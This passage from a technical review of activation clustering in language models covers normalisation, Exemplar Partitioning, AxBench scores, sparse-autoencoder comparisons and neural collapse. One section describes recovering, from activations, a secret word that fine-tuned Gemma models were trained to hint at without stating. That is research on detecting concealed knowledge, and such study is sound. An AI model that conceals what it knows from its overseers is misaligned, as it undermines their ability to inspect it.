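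These effects are small, but the mechanism described above can't produce the switches in Llama-3-8B. The models always chose the most probable token, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. A LayerNorm bias could change it in the other models, but Llama uses RMSNorm, which has no bias. The selected neurons must therefore also affect some tokens' scores directly. Tighidet and colleagues also report that these neurons have smaller weights than others in Llama-3-8B, so the large weights found in GPT-2 don't identify entropy neurons in every model.

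At the last layer, the information about confidence from entropy neurons survives unit-sphere normalisation, because a longer $n$ also turns the activation towards the ignored directions. Entropy neurons are therefore not a reason to keep the norms there. In the example above, $u$ and $u + n$ rank the tokens identically but have a cosine of 0.8, which puts them 37 degrees apart. Last-layer clusters could therefore separate activations by confidence even when the model predicts the same token. An analyst who wants to ignore confidence can remove the component in the ignored directions before normalising, or compare the lists of token scores by their correlation, which doesn't change when all the scores in one list shrink by the same factor.

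### When to keep the norm as a separate number

Discarding the norms of middle-layer activations removes information about how much later updates will change each activation's direction. If two activations have the same direction and context, the next attention or MLP sublayer produces the same output for both, but they can still lead to different predictions if one is much longer. This rarely matters for last tokens in Llama and Qwen models, but it matters more in Gemma 2 and in any dataset that mixes first tokens with ordinary ones.

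A researcher also needs the norm when putting an activation back into the model. A unit vector or a rescaled centroid has no natural length in the stream, so the researcher has to choose one. If activations in the stream usually have length 20, a vector of length one would lose most of its influence after the next update, and the experiment might wrongly suggest that its direction has little effect.

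Storing the norm separately is usually better than adding it to the unit vector as an extra coordinate. An extra coordinate would need a weight, and a large enough weight would make the clusters depend on norm alone. If the norm is stored separately, the analyst can cluster by direction, then split each cluster into a half with larger norms and a half with smaller norms. If the two halves lead to different next-token distributions, the norm may carry information that the cluster label misses, although the halves could also differ slightly in direction. Rescaling some activations in the running model would distinguish between these explanations.

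The norm should be recorded before centring, because afterwards the length measures distance from the dataset's mean, which depends on the sample and does not determine how far a later update turns the stream. Logarithms are convenient because the effect of a norm depends on ratios. Doubling the norm from 10 to 20 halves the relative size of the next update, as does doubling it from 100 to 200.

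## The view that clusters group inputs with shared meaning

Clusters of normalised activations are usually easy to name, even though the clustering algorithm has no labels. For example, the texts in one cluster may all mention places, while those in another are all about medicine. On the shared-meaning view, this happens because the model has learned to represent inputs of the same kind with activations that point in similar directions.

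Researchers use "meaning" loosely. They generally count a cluster as meaningful if a person, or a language model acting as judge, can say what its inputs have in common, which could be a topic, a grammatical role or a single repeated word. A cluster of texts about grief supports this view better than a cluster of occurrences of "in", because a text search for the word would produce the same cluster.

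### From word classes to maps of concepts

The idea is older than transformers. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words was represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so "dog" was no closer to "cat" than to "smash". After training, Elman averaged the network's 150 internal values over all occurrences of each word and merged the closest words step by step into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, then divided the verbs by whether they take a direct object and the nouns into animate and inanimate things, with separate branches for humans, large animals and small animals.

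Averaging over contexts can make words of the same category look alike even in an untrained network. Elman therefore also clustered all roughly 27,000 occurrences individually, and none landed in another word's branch. He also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in new sentences. Without any more training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

Elman's network had access only to the order of words, not to the things they refer to, and Elman noted that "the content of the categories is not known to the network". Chater and Conkey (1992) repeated the experiment in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* and got a messier tree. They also calculated the probability of each word following each other word directly from the sentences, without a network. Clustering these probabilities produced a tree much like the network's. (Their network gave cleaner groups when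 they averaged its states by the word to be predicted, which fits the shared-behaviour reading better.) Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a tree of this kind shows only that a network has learned statistics of word order.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what the image classifier InceptionV1 had learned. They took one activation from each of a million photographs and arranged the activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. They then divided the layout into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image to represent each average. The map had areas for animal heads, fur, beaches, fruit and printed text. They compare single neurons to letters, and the common combinations of neurons shown on the map to words.

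Carter and colleagues also tested their interpretation of the map. One feature that supported "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, so they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network then classified the photograph as "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. This is stronger evidence than a label that merely seems plausible, because the interpretation led to a prediction that could have failed. But the cells of the map were not clusters. When they tried k-means and two other clustering methods, the images for the centroids looked worse and were harder to interpret.

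### How Exemplar Partitioning works

For language models, the most developed clustering method is Exemplar Partitioning, Rumbelow's version of the leader clustering described in the first section. It has five steps:

1. **Centre.** Take a calibration sample of activations, average their unit vectors to get a direction, and scale it to the average extent of the raw activations along that direction. The result is the centre $\mu$.
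2. **Normalise.** Subtract $\mu$ from each activation and scale the result to length one.
3. **Set the threshold.** Compute the cosine distances between pairs of activations in the sample and take the $p$-th percentile. With $p = 1$, two activations are within the threshold if they are as close as the closest 1% of pairs.
4. **Join or start.** Run leader clustering on the text with this threshold, so that each activation either joins an existing region or starts a new one.
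5. **Stop at saturation.** Finish when a whole batch, normally 16,384 activations, starts no new region.

The finished set of regions is called a dictionary. Any later activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, no matter how far away that exemplar is.

A percentile adapts the threshold to each layer, unlike a fixed distance, but it does not determine the number of regions. With $p = 1$, an average activation has 1% of the others within the threshold, so a hundred regions would be enough if they were equally full and never overlapped. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the method needed 5,796. Neighbourhoods on the sphere overlap heavily, and activations in sparse areas have few neighbours to share a region with, so many of these regions probably contain very little of the text.

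Exemplars stay fixed because Rumbelow found that if each region is represented by the running average of its members, some averages drift towards the overall mean and their regions take in most of the data. The program still records each region's average, called the region mean, for later use. Building the 5,796 regions took 3.6 million activations, about a thousandth of the 4 billion used to train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the comparison below, though the two methods do different amounts of computation per activation.

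### Detecting concepts

The main evidence that these regions are meaningful comes from *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person", taken from automatic descriptions of SAE features. Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half of the texts in each set contain the concept. A detector scores every text, and its AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

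To use a region as a detector, Rumbelow takes the cosine between the region mean and each token's activation, and scores the text by its highest cosine. For each concept, the training texts decide which region to use. These are the results at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it:

| Detector | What it does with the labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a method from AxBench | trains a direction for each concept | 0.965 |
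| Difference in means, or a linear probe | fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region means | picks one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | fits a classifier to the words in the text | 0.931 |
| SAE, best feature | picks one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | picks one of 5,796 regions | 0.832 |
| SAE, the feature that supplied the concept | nothing | 0.755 |

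The 0.937 score comes from the latest version of the paper. When Rumbelow first announced the method, it scored 0.881 at the same threshold, which put it behind the best SAE baseline instead of ahead.

Picking a detector with labelled examples raises the SAE's score from 0.755 to 0.911, although the benchmark's concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's own features. The exemplars do much worse than the region means, so the first activation to arrive often represents its region poorly.

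The benchmark also doesn't directly test the shared-meaning reading. The detector uses a region's mean as a direction, without checking which region a token belongs to. A high score shows that the mean points towards activations from texts with the concept, but not that the region's members share the concept or that most activations expressing it fall inside the region.

### Do the regions survive a reshuffle?

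If regions reflect meaning, the same regions should form when the text comes in a different order. Rumbelow built dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using five different orders at each of three thresholds, then matched the regions in every pair of dictionaries to maximize the overall similarity between matched region means.

Some regions came back much more reliably than others, and a number from a single run predicts which:

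$$D = \log_{10}(n c^2),$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $c$ is the length of the average of their unit vectors. Multiplying out that average gives $nc^2 = 1 + (n-1)\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine between two members, so $D$ is high for regions that are both large and tight. Its rank correlation with stability was about 0.68 at every threshold. In the fifth of regions with the highest $D$, the average cosine between matched means was 0.80 to 0.83. In the lowest fifth it was 0.59 to 0.62.

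These cosines are far higher than random directions would give, but they correspond to angles of about 35 and 53 degrees. If neighbouring regions in one dictionary are only 35 degrees apart, a stable region may have moved the full distance to its neighbour. An analyst can use $D$ to discard the least reliable regions, but should not treat the boundaries of the others as fixed. SAEs have a similar weakness, since training with a different random seed gives a different set of features.

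### Judging clusters by their examples

The recursive k-means study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which split 64 clusters into 2,048, used a more direct test, assigning nearly 25 million activations from 50,000 documents to the finished clusters. Several clusters contain the word "in", each in a different setting: after a verb, in medical text, or at the start of a sentence.

To check that such patterns were not imagined, the study gave a language model two sets of 20 snippets with the relevant token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to pick the set that belonged together. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters, compared with 79% for features of an SAE trained on the same layer.

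The comparison with the SAE is unfair, as the study notes. The judge saw the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, those were the top 0.01% of about 161,000 activations per cluster. The SAE had 65,536 features and a smaller sample, which left about 39 examples per feature, so the judge saw the top half. Weak examples of an SAE feature are often hard to interpret. Finer clusters don't remove the problem, because even with 2,048 clusters, 20 examples are the top 0.4% of about 5,000 activations per cluster. Drawing examples at random from each cluster or feature would be fairer, and would also test whole clusters instead of their most typical members.

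The 97% is still evidence that the cluster centres are coherent. But 20 snippets with the same marked word would easily pass this test, whatever they were about.

Most cluster labels have no such check, because someone reads the examples and then chooses a label that fits. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give some idea of how easy this is. Their method starts from k-means centroids and then learns a shape for each region. It describes an activation $x$ in region $k$ as

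$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ contains ten directions in which its members vary, $z$ gives the position along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They fitted up to 32,000 such regions to 100 million activations. When they labelled a sample of regions and directions, the annotators could answer "no pattern", but neither the human annotators nor the language model often did. Perhaps nearly all the regions have a pattern. It is also possible that a willing reader can find something in common among almost any set of similar texts.

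### Words or meanings?

The bag-of-words score is the result in the AxBench table that is hardest to reconcile with the view that clusters group inputs with shared meaning. The classifier uses only which words a text contains, without their order or any activations, yet it scores 0.931, against 0.937 for the best regions.

The way Wu and colleagues built the texts helps explain this. For texts with the concept, they asked GPT-4o-mini to answer an instruction and work the concept into its answer, which tends to leave words that give the concept away. Most texts without the concept are Gemma's own answers to unrelated instructions. The test set also has harder negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept is rivers, a harder negative might use "bank" in a text about money. Even with these included, word counts separate most texts with the concept from those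 without it.

A benchmark that a bag-of-words classifier can nearly solve can't show that the regions capture anything beyond words. The regions may still capture more, because the classifier learns from labelled examples of each concept, whereas the regions exist before any labels are used and one of them happens to match the concept.

Other results suggest that whether clusters group inputs by shared meaning depends on the model. Shafran and colleagues sorted sampled regions into narrow ones, such as a region of occurrences of "National", and broad ones, such as a region of texts about film genres. As they increased the number of regions, Gemma-2-2B's became mostly narrow, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000. They suggest that architecture, including where normalisation steps are placed, may be partly responsible. If so, the AxBench result for Gemma comes from a model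 whose activations cluster by word more than most, and a test on Llama might support the shared-meaning view more strongly.

Within a narrow region, the word stays the same but its use varies in an orderly way. In the "National" region, one direction leads towards sports leagues and another towards committees and commissions. Position within the region therefore also reflects meaning, which a cluster label alone would not show.

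One of Rumbelow's experiments ruled out word identity by keeping the tokens the same throughout. It used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. All the activations came from the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, which are the same in every conversation. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original, then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, some region had the secret word among its top four tokens. For the other four, related words such as "novels" and "musicians" ranked highly when the secret word was "book" or "song", but nothing relevant did for "rock" or "salt".

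Here the correct label existed before anyone looked at the clusters. This only partly answers the worry about labels chosen afterwards, because Rumbelow knew the secret word when picking the best region for each model. A rule that used only the two regions with the largest surplus of activations from the trained model found the word in 13 of 21 models. The result also fits the shared-behaviour reading, because at those two tokens the model is about to give a hint about the secret word.

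Word identity also doesn't explain how tuned models group harmful prompts, since clustering prompts by their words separates harmful from benign ones far less well than clustering them by the models' activations. A later section discusses whether the grouping reflects the prompts' topic or the model's coming refusal.

### One concept in many regions

Even a cluster that reflects meaning may not correspond to a concept, because an activation usually carries several pieces of information and a cluster can't separate them. In Rumbelow's example, the activation for a colour word might encode the colour most strongly, then the language of the sentence, then the word's grammatical role.

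To see what follows, let the normalised activation be a sum of three perpendicular parts with lengths 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, whose squares add up to 1. Assume also that different colours are perpendicular to each other, and likewise different languages and roles. The cosine between two activations is then the sum of the squares of the parts they share:

| Shared by the two activations | Cosine |
|---|---|
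| colour and language | 0.89 |
| colour and role | 0.75 |
| colour only | 0.64 |
| language and role | 0.36 |
| language only | 0.25 |

A cosine threshold of 0.6 produces one region for each colour, with French and English words together. At 0.8, each colour splits by language, and at 0.95 it splits again by role. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, that makes 10, 20 and then 60 regions. No threshold produces a region for French, because "rouge" is always closer to "red" than to "bleu". An analyst who wanted to collect the French words would have to notice that ten separate regions belong together.

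Rumbelow observed this in Gemma-2-2B with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A loose threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A tighter one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. The colour in brackets never got a region of its own, but the activations still contained that information. With three regions, the nearest matched the final colour, the second-nearest the colour in brackets, and the farthest the colour missing from the prompt. The distances to several exemplars can therefore reveal information that the cluster label omits.

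Region labels retain much of the information in the activations. Rumbelow trained linear classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from how often its tokens fell into each of 20,295 regions. These classifiers reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the activations themselves. If guessing is right half the time on these tasks, this is about 80% of the possible improvement over guessing.

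Shafran and colleagues found a similar division between coarse and fine information. When they edited Gemma's activations to change facts such as which continent a place is in, using only the regions' centres worked as well as also using the directions within regions. But on a task that requires the model to track the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using the centres alone cut the success rate from 80% to 39%.

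They also found that broad concepts spread over neighbouring regions. For example, the regions for happiness and surprise lie in a larger neighbourhood for emotions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. On this view, a concept is a group of clusters. That makes it more plausible that clusters group inputs with shared meaning, but the analyst has to decide which clusters belong to each concept.

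An online critic of Exemplar Partitioning used happiness to illustrate the same problem. One region might contain happy texts about sunshine and another happy texts about food. Both would separate happy texts from sad ones, but neither would cover happiness as a whole. The critic also asked why anyone needs unsupervised clusters when a few labelled examples are enough to find a direction for a known concept.

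Rumbelow replied that nobody knows how a model of realistic size represents happiness. The model may have learned two separate representations, and a method that forces them into one would produce a tidy feature that misdescribes the model. A method that uses labelled examples can only find what someone thought to look for. A harmfulness detector trained on the known kinds of harm could perform very well in tests and still miss a kind that nobody had included. Rumbelow agreed that the best tests change activations and observe the effect, but called the early experiments of this kind inconclusive.

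The reply about labelled examples is convincing, but the one about happiness is incomplete. A split between regions may reflect two representations, but the colour prompts show that the method can also cause such a split. The colour in brackets affected the distances in the same way whatever the final colour was, which suggests a common representation, yet this representation was still divided between regions.

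### What clusters and SAE features assume

An SAE avoids this kind of splitting by making a different assumption. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to rewrite each activation as a sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are directions that are fixed for all inputs, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so each activation uses only a small fraction of them. In the colour example, an ideal SAE needs one feature for each colour, language and role, for a total of 15 features instead of 60 regions. Adding an eleventh colour would require one more feature, compared with six more regions.

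| | Exemplar Partitioning | Gaussian regions of Shafran and colleagues | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | a region around a real activation | a region with its own directions of variation | a direction that applies everywhere |
| Description of an activation | its nearest exemplar | a centre plus a shift within the region | a sum of several features |
| Number of units | depends on the data and the threshold | chosen in advance | chosen in advance |
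| Norm of the activation | discarded | kept | kept, up to a common factor |

How each method treats norms affects what it learns. Templeton and colleagues rescaled all activations by one common number, which preserved their relative lengths. With a squared-error loss, the same relative error therefore counts a hundred times as much for an activation ten times as long. Projecting activations onto the unit sphere removes this difference.

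Sums of fixed directions represent some concepts poorly. In Llama's activations, the seven days of the week lie in a circle, so no single direction represents the day. An SAE has to spread it over several features, without indicating that they are related. Clusters can easily represent the days, with one cluster for each. Clusters therefore suit properties that take one of several values and dominate the activation, while SAE features suit weaker properties that occur in many combinations.

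The two methods produce largely different results. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that score highest on each region's direction with those that most strongly activate each SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B. With 203 regions, about one in five regions had a close match among the SAE's features. With 20,295 regions, about one in nine did, and 6.7% of the SAE's features had a close match among the regions. The low overlap doesn't show which method is missing concepts, because both could be describing the same information in different units.

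Shafran and colleagues compared how interpretable the two methods' descriptions are by breaking 50 activations for each method into parts and measuring how much of the total length came from parts that made sense in context. The average was 96% for their regions and 29% for SAE features, but the standards differed. An SAE feature passed only if its published description, which a language model had written, was relevant to the text. The shift within a region passed if annotators could see a concept that the activation shared with its neighbours but not with distant members. The 29% therefore depends partly on the quality of the published descriptions, and the 96% partly on how easily people find something in common among neighbouring texts.

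Detection results also don't show which method is better for steering, or changing a model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues ranked SAEs low at steering too, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at this task.

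## The view that clusters group inputs with shared predictions

On the simplest version of the shared-behaviour reading, activations cluster because the model is about to make similar next-token predictions. At the last layer this follows almost directly from the architecture, because the model uses that layer's activation only to compute the next-token distribution. Activations in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for clusters, are much less closely related to the prediction.

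### Why equal predictions force equal activations

Let $n$ and $n'$ be the normalised last-layer activations for two contexts, where a context is all the text the model has read so far. The score of token $v$ is $w_v \cdot n$ in the first context and $w_v \cdot n'$ in the second, where $w_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the two next-token distributions are equal exactly when some constant $c$ satisfies

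$$w_v \cdot (n - n') = c \quad \text{for every token } v.$$

Averaging over the vocabulary gives $\bar{w} \cdot (n - n') = c$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average row. Subtracting this from each equation leaves

$$(w_v - \bar{w}) \cdot (n - n') = 0 \quad \text{for every token } v.$$

The difference $n - n'$ is therefore perpendicular to every centred row. If the centred rows span all $d$ dimensions (full rank), only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $n = n'$.

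Full rank requires more tokens than dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar condition and notes that GPT-2 can easily meet it because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

Without full rank, activations that point in different directions can give identical predictions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the rows for three tokens are (1, 3), (2, 3) and (5, 3). The second coordinate of an activation then adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) therefore give identical predictions, although they are at right angles.

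If two contexts have the same activations after RMSNorm with no zero gains, their activations pointed in the same direction before it, so the two contexts share a point on the unit sphere. LayerNorm also discards the component along the all-ones vector, so with LayerNorm the original directions can differ slightly.

The argument does not establish how far apart two activations must be to give different predictions, and a small angle can be enough. In Llama-2-70B, for example, if an unembedding row of average length has a cosine of 0.1 with a normalised activation, turning the activation 3 degrees away from the row lowers the score of that row's token by about 7. The token then becomes about a thousand times less likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. The activations for the breakfast prompts ending in "a" and "an" must differ at the last layer, but they could still be close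 enough for a clustering algorithm to put them in the same cluster.

At earlier layers, two contexts can have unrelated last-token activations and still end in the same prediction, because later layers can turn different activations into the same final one. Later layers also bring in information from other positions, so two contexts with nearly identical last-token activations can end in different predictions if their earlier tokens differ. At layer 10, for example, the information that will lead to "Paris" may still be in the activation for "Tower" and not yet in the one for the last token.

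### When predictions are only nearly equal

Different contexts rarely have exactly the same next-token distribution, so an analyst needs to know whether nearly equal distributions imply nearly equal activations. The usual measure of the difference between distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee that their activations are similar. They start with a model whose unembedding rows all have length $\rho$ and in which every input's activation lies closest to the row of its predicted token. They make the second model by shuffling the rows among the tokens and moving each activation so that it keeps the same angle to its predicted token's row. As $\rho$ grows, both models become almost certain of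 the same tokens, and the divergence between their predictions goes to zero. The activations stay fixed, and no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

The theorem concerns two models, but confident predictions have a similar effect on two contexts within one model. Take a two-dimensional model with four tokens, whose rows have length $\rho$ and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two activations of length one lie at 30 and −30 degrees, so both are closest to the first token's row:

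| Row length $\rho$ | Probability of the first token, in both contexts | KL divergence | Angle between the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 0.69 | 60° |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.013 | 60° |

With the longer rows, the predictions are almost identical but the activations are as far apart as before. The second token's log-probability still differs by 20 between the two contexts, but the token is so unlikely in both that it hardly affects the KL divergence. In general, two contexts that make the model almost certain of "Paris" can have quite different last-layer activations if different unlikely tokens rank next.

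Nielsen and colleagues get a guarantee by defining a distance between models based on log-probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens much more weight. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the width. This bound is loose for large models, since at a width of 4,096 it is 8,192 times the distance.

In practice, image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs sometimes had very different representations even though they performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the representations of large models may differ less than in the worst case.

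Activations with nearly the same predictions can also differ in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, such as those that entropy neurons write into. Suppose two activations share the part $u$ that affects the scores, but one also contains a vector $n$ in the ignored directions and the other contains $-n$. If $n$ is three-quarters as long as $u$, the two predictions are almost the same, yet the activations are 74 degrees apart. Activations with nearly equal predictions therefore need not be close, even if the unembedding matrix has full rank.

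### Collapse during training

Training gives another reason to expect last-layer activations to gather by prediction. When researchers train a classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, well beyond the point where it stops making mistakes on its training data, the last layer often develops a regular pattern called neural collapse:

- The activations of each class shrink towards their average.
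- The class averages, after centring, have equal norms and are all at the same angle to one another.
- Each class's row in the final matrix lines up with the class average.
- The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

With four classes in three dimensions, the averages lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, the cosine between any two of $C$ centred averages is $-1/(C-1)$.

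A language model is a classifier with one class for each token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the pattern in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Language modelling breaks all four conditions under which collapse usually occurs:

| Usual condition | Language modelling on TinyStories |
|---|---|
| At most $d + 1$ classes | 29,233 tokens, with widths from 64 to 1,024 |
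| Equally common classes | about 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| The same input always has the same label | over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of these continue with a comma |
| Training continues past zero error | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. For each token, they averaged the last-layer activations of all the contexts that the token followed. In larger models trained for longer, the activations for each token varied less relative to the distances between averages, and the averages spread more evenly over the sphere. The models' predictions also more often matched the token whose average was nearest to the activation. However, the unembedding rows did not line up more closely with the averages. Models closer to collapse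 tended to predict new stories better, even among models that differed only in the random seed.

Activations tend to cluster by next token, but this clustering can't be complete. "Once upon a time" has the same activation whether the next token is a comma or something else, so that activation can't sit at the average for each possible next token at once. Wu and Papyan cite earlier work on inputs with several labels, which found that the average activation for these inputs is the mean of the average activations for each label. If language models behave similarly, the activation for an ambiguous context lies between the clusters of its possible next tokens. Most text is ambiguous to some degree, so many activations would lie between clusters, with no clear boundaries. The stories use only about 1,500 different words, so the pattern may be weaker in models trained on ordinary text.

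*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) offers a theory that allows for ambiguity. It predicts that contexts followed by similar sets of words come to point in similar directions during training, however often each word occurs. For example, suppose a comma follows one context 75% of the time and "there" follows it 25% of the time, while another context has the opposite proportions. Two other tokens never follow either context. The model can represent these facts with the scores

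$$(A + 0.55,\; A - 0.55,\; -A,\; -A) \quad \text{and} \quad (A - 0.55,\; A + 0.55,\; -A,\; -A).$$

The gap of 1.1 between the first two scores produces the right proportions, so it stops growing once the model has learned them. The loss keeps falling as $A$ grows because the last two tokens never occur. The cosine between the two lists of scores rises from 0.74 at $A = 1$ to 0.99 at $A = 5$. The two lists still give different proportions at $A = 5$, but their directions depend almost entirely on which tokens are possible.

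If the theory holds for real models, last-layer clusters would reflect which tokens can come next more than how likely each one is. But Wang (2026) notes in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that the theory uses an unconstrained-feature model, in which each context's vector can take any value. A transformer computes all these vectors with the same weights, so it may give similar inputs similar activations even when different tokens follow them. Most long contexts also occur only once in the training data, with just one of their possible next tokens, so the model has to infer the others from similar contexts.

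### How prediction can produce groups that look like meanings

Training on prediction alone can produce clusters with an obvious topic, as the word trees of Elman and of Chater and Conkey suggested. Such a cluster therefore does not necessarily support the shared-meaning reading over the shared-behaviour reading.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how this can happen. A table with a row for each word and a column for each context can record whether the word ever follows the context in the training data. Many columns resemble one another because, for instance, the same nouns can follow many contexts. The centred table's strongest patterns are its principal components, the directions along which its entries vary most. According to the paper, linguistic concepts emerge as these components in a trained model's representations.

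Wang proves a related result about token embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens in the final prediction step. If a model predicts accurately, the distance between two tokens' embeddings reflects how different the tokens' contexts are. The guarantee weakens when either token is rare. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the rank correlation between embedding distance and context difference was 0.79 across all 120 pairs of groups, though the model was never given the group labels.

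These results make it hard to infer a cluster's cause from its topic. Medical texts may cluster because they mean similar things or because similar words follow them, and similar next words can make a cluster appear to be based on meaning. Wang also notes that different sets of vectors can give the same predictions, as with the rescaled coordinates discussed earlier, so the theory can determine which contexts should coincide but not the angles between the rest.

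### How closely cosine distance follows predictions

In the six models that Mudarisov and colleagues tested, the less probable an endpoint's top prediction was after a given passage, the farther that endpoint (a last-layer activation) tended to lie from the passage's own endpoint in cosine distance. With Euclidean distance, this trend was statistically significant in only four of the models, as one would expect if differences in norm obscure the effect of direction.

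Endpoints with the same top prediction were also closer together on average than endpoints with different top predictions, in every model and by both distances. The groups can still overlap, so each token doesn't necessarily have a separate cluster.

Mudarisov and colleagues also compared the distance between two endpoints with the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. For cosine distance, the correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear relationship accounts for 6% to 40% of the variation.

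These correlations are low, even though the activation's direction determines the prediction at this layer. But the derivation above only implies that identical predictions have identical activations. It doesn't imply that divergence rises with distance. The unembedding amplifies some directions and nearly removes others, while cosine distance weights all directions equally. KL divergence also depends mostly on the likely tokens. So even at the last layer, the ordinary angle between two activations is only a rough guide to how similar their predictions are.

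Shared input words could also explain part of the link between endpoints and predictions. Many passages that end in "United" lead to the prediction "States", so their endpoints may be close because the passages share the word "United". Mudarisov and colleagues examined the effect of the last input token, but in a separate analysis, which tested whether a passage's early activations are already closer to its own endpoint than to others.

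That analysis used 2,000 passages per model, 40 for each of 50 common final tokens. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the endpoints from passages with the same final token were closer to an activation than its own endpoint was, compared with 6% of those from passages with a different final token. In Gemma-7B, the figures were 25% and 6%. The final token therefore accounts for much of the similarity in early layers.

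The final token doesn't fully explain why an activation is close to its own endpoint. In all six models, an activation was still closer to its own endpoint than to the average endpoint from passages with the same final token. Removing the direction of that token's embedding did not eliminate this difference, as measured by cosine distance, and excluding passages from the same document hardly changed it. The rest of the passage therefore probably contributes too. However, these controls don't test whether endpoints with the same top prediction are close only because their passages end in the same token. Repeating the comparison of top predictions among passages with the same final token would test this.

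### Where related prompts cluster

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, by Nelson Guda, looks for clusters relative to the predicted token's unembedding row. It covers eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and divides each residual stream vector into four perpendicular parts:

| Part | How Guda finds it | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| P | the component along the predicted token's unembedding row | 1 |
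| D | the directions in which the prompts vary most, after removing P | 2 to 12 |
| S | the directions in which they vary most, after removing P and D | 4 to 16 |
| F | everything else | thousands |

Guda calls P, D and S the "prediction interface" and describes D as closer to the prediction than S or F. This order reflects how much the prompts vary in each part. D, S and F are all perpendicular to the predicted token's row, so none is closer to it in angle.

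To see where related prompts cluster, Guda compared cosines between prompts in the same group with cosines between prompts in different groups. The main measure is the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations. On a set of short questions, this difference was between 1.55 and 1.91 in D for eight instruction-tuned models, so prompts in the same group were much more similar there. It was between 0.47 and 1.35 for the corresponding base models. In F, prompts in the same group were slightly less similar than prompts in different groups in 27 of 30 cases, across ten instruction-tuned models and three sets of prompts.

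The clustering in D comes partly from the method. D contains the directions in which the prompts vary most, and a dataset with distinct groups will usually vary most between the groups. Guda found that the predicted token's row is 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, averaged over the layers. Removing the row's direction should therefore change those axes only slightly, and an ordinary analysis of variation without this step would probably find similar clusters.

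A small example suggests that the method can force the reversal in F, which Guda lists among the findings it does not force. Suppose the prompts in one group lie at (5, 1) and (5, −1), and those in the other lie at (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The points vary most along the first axis, which separates the groups. Removing that axis leaves 1 and −1 in each group. The two members of a group then point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, while the cosines between groups average 0. Prompts in the same group look less similar than prompts in different groups because the method has removed what each group had in common.

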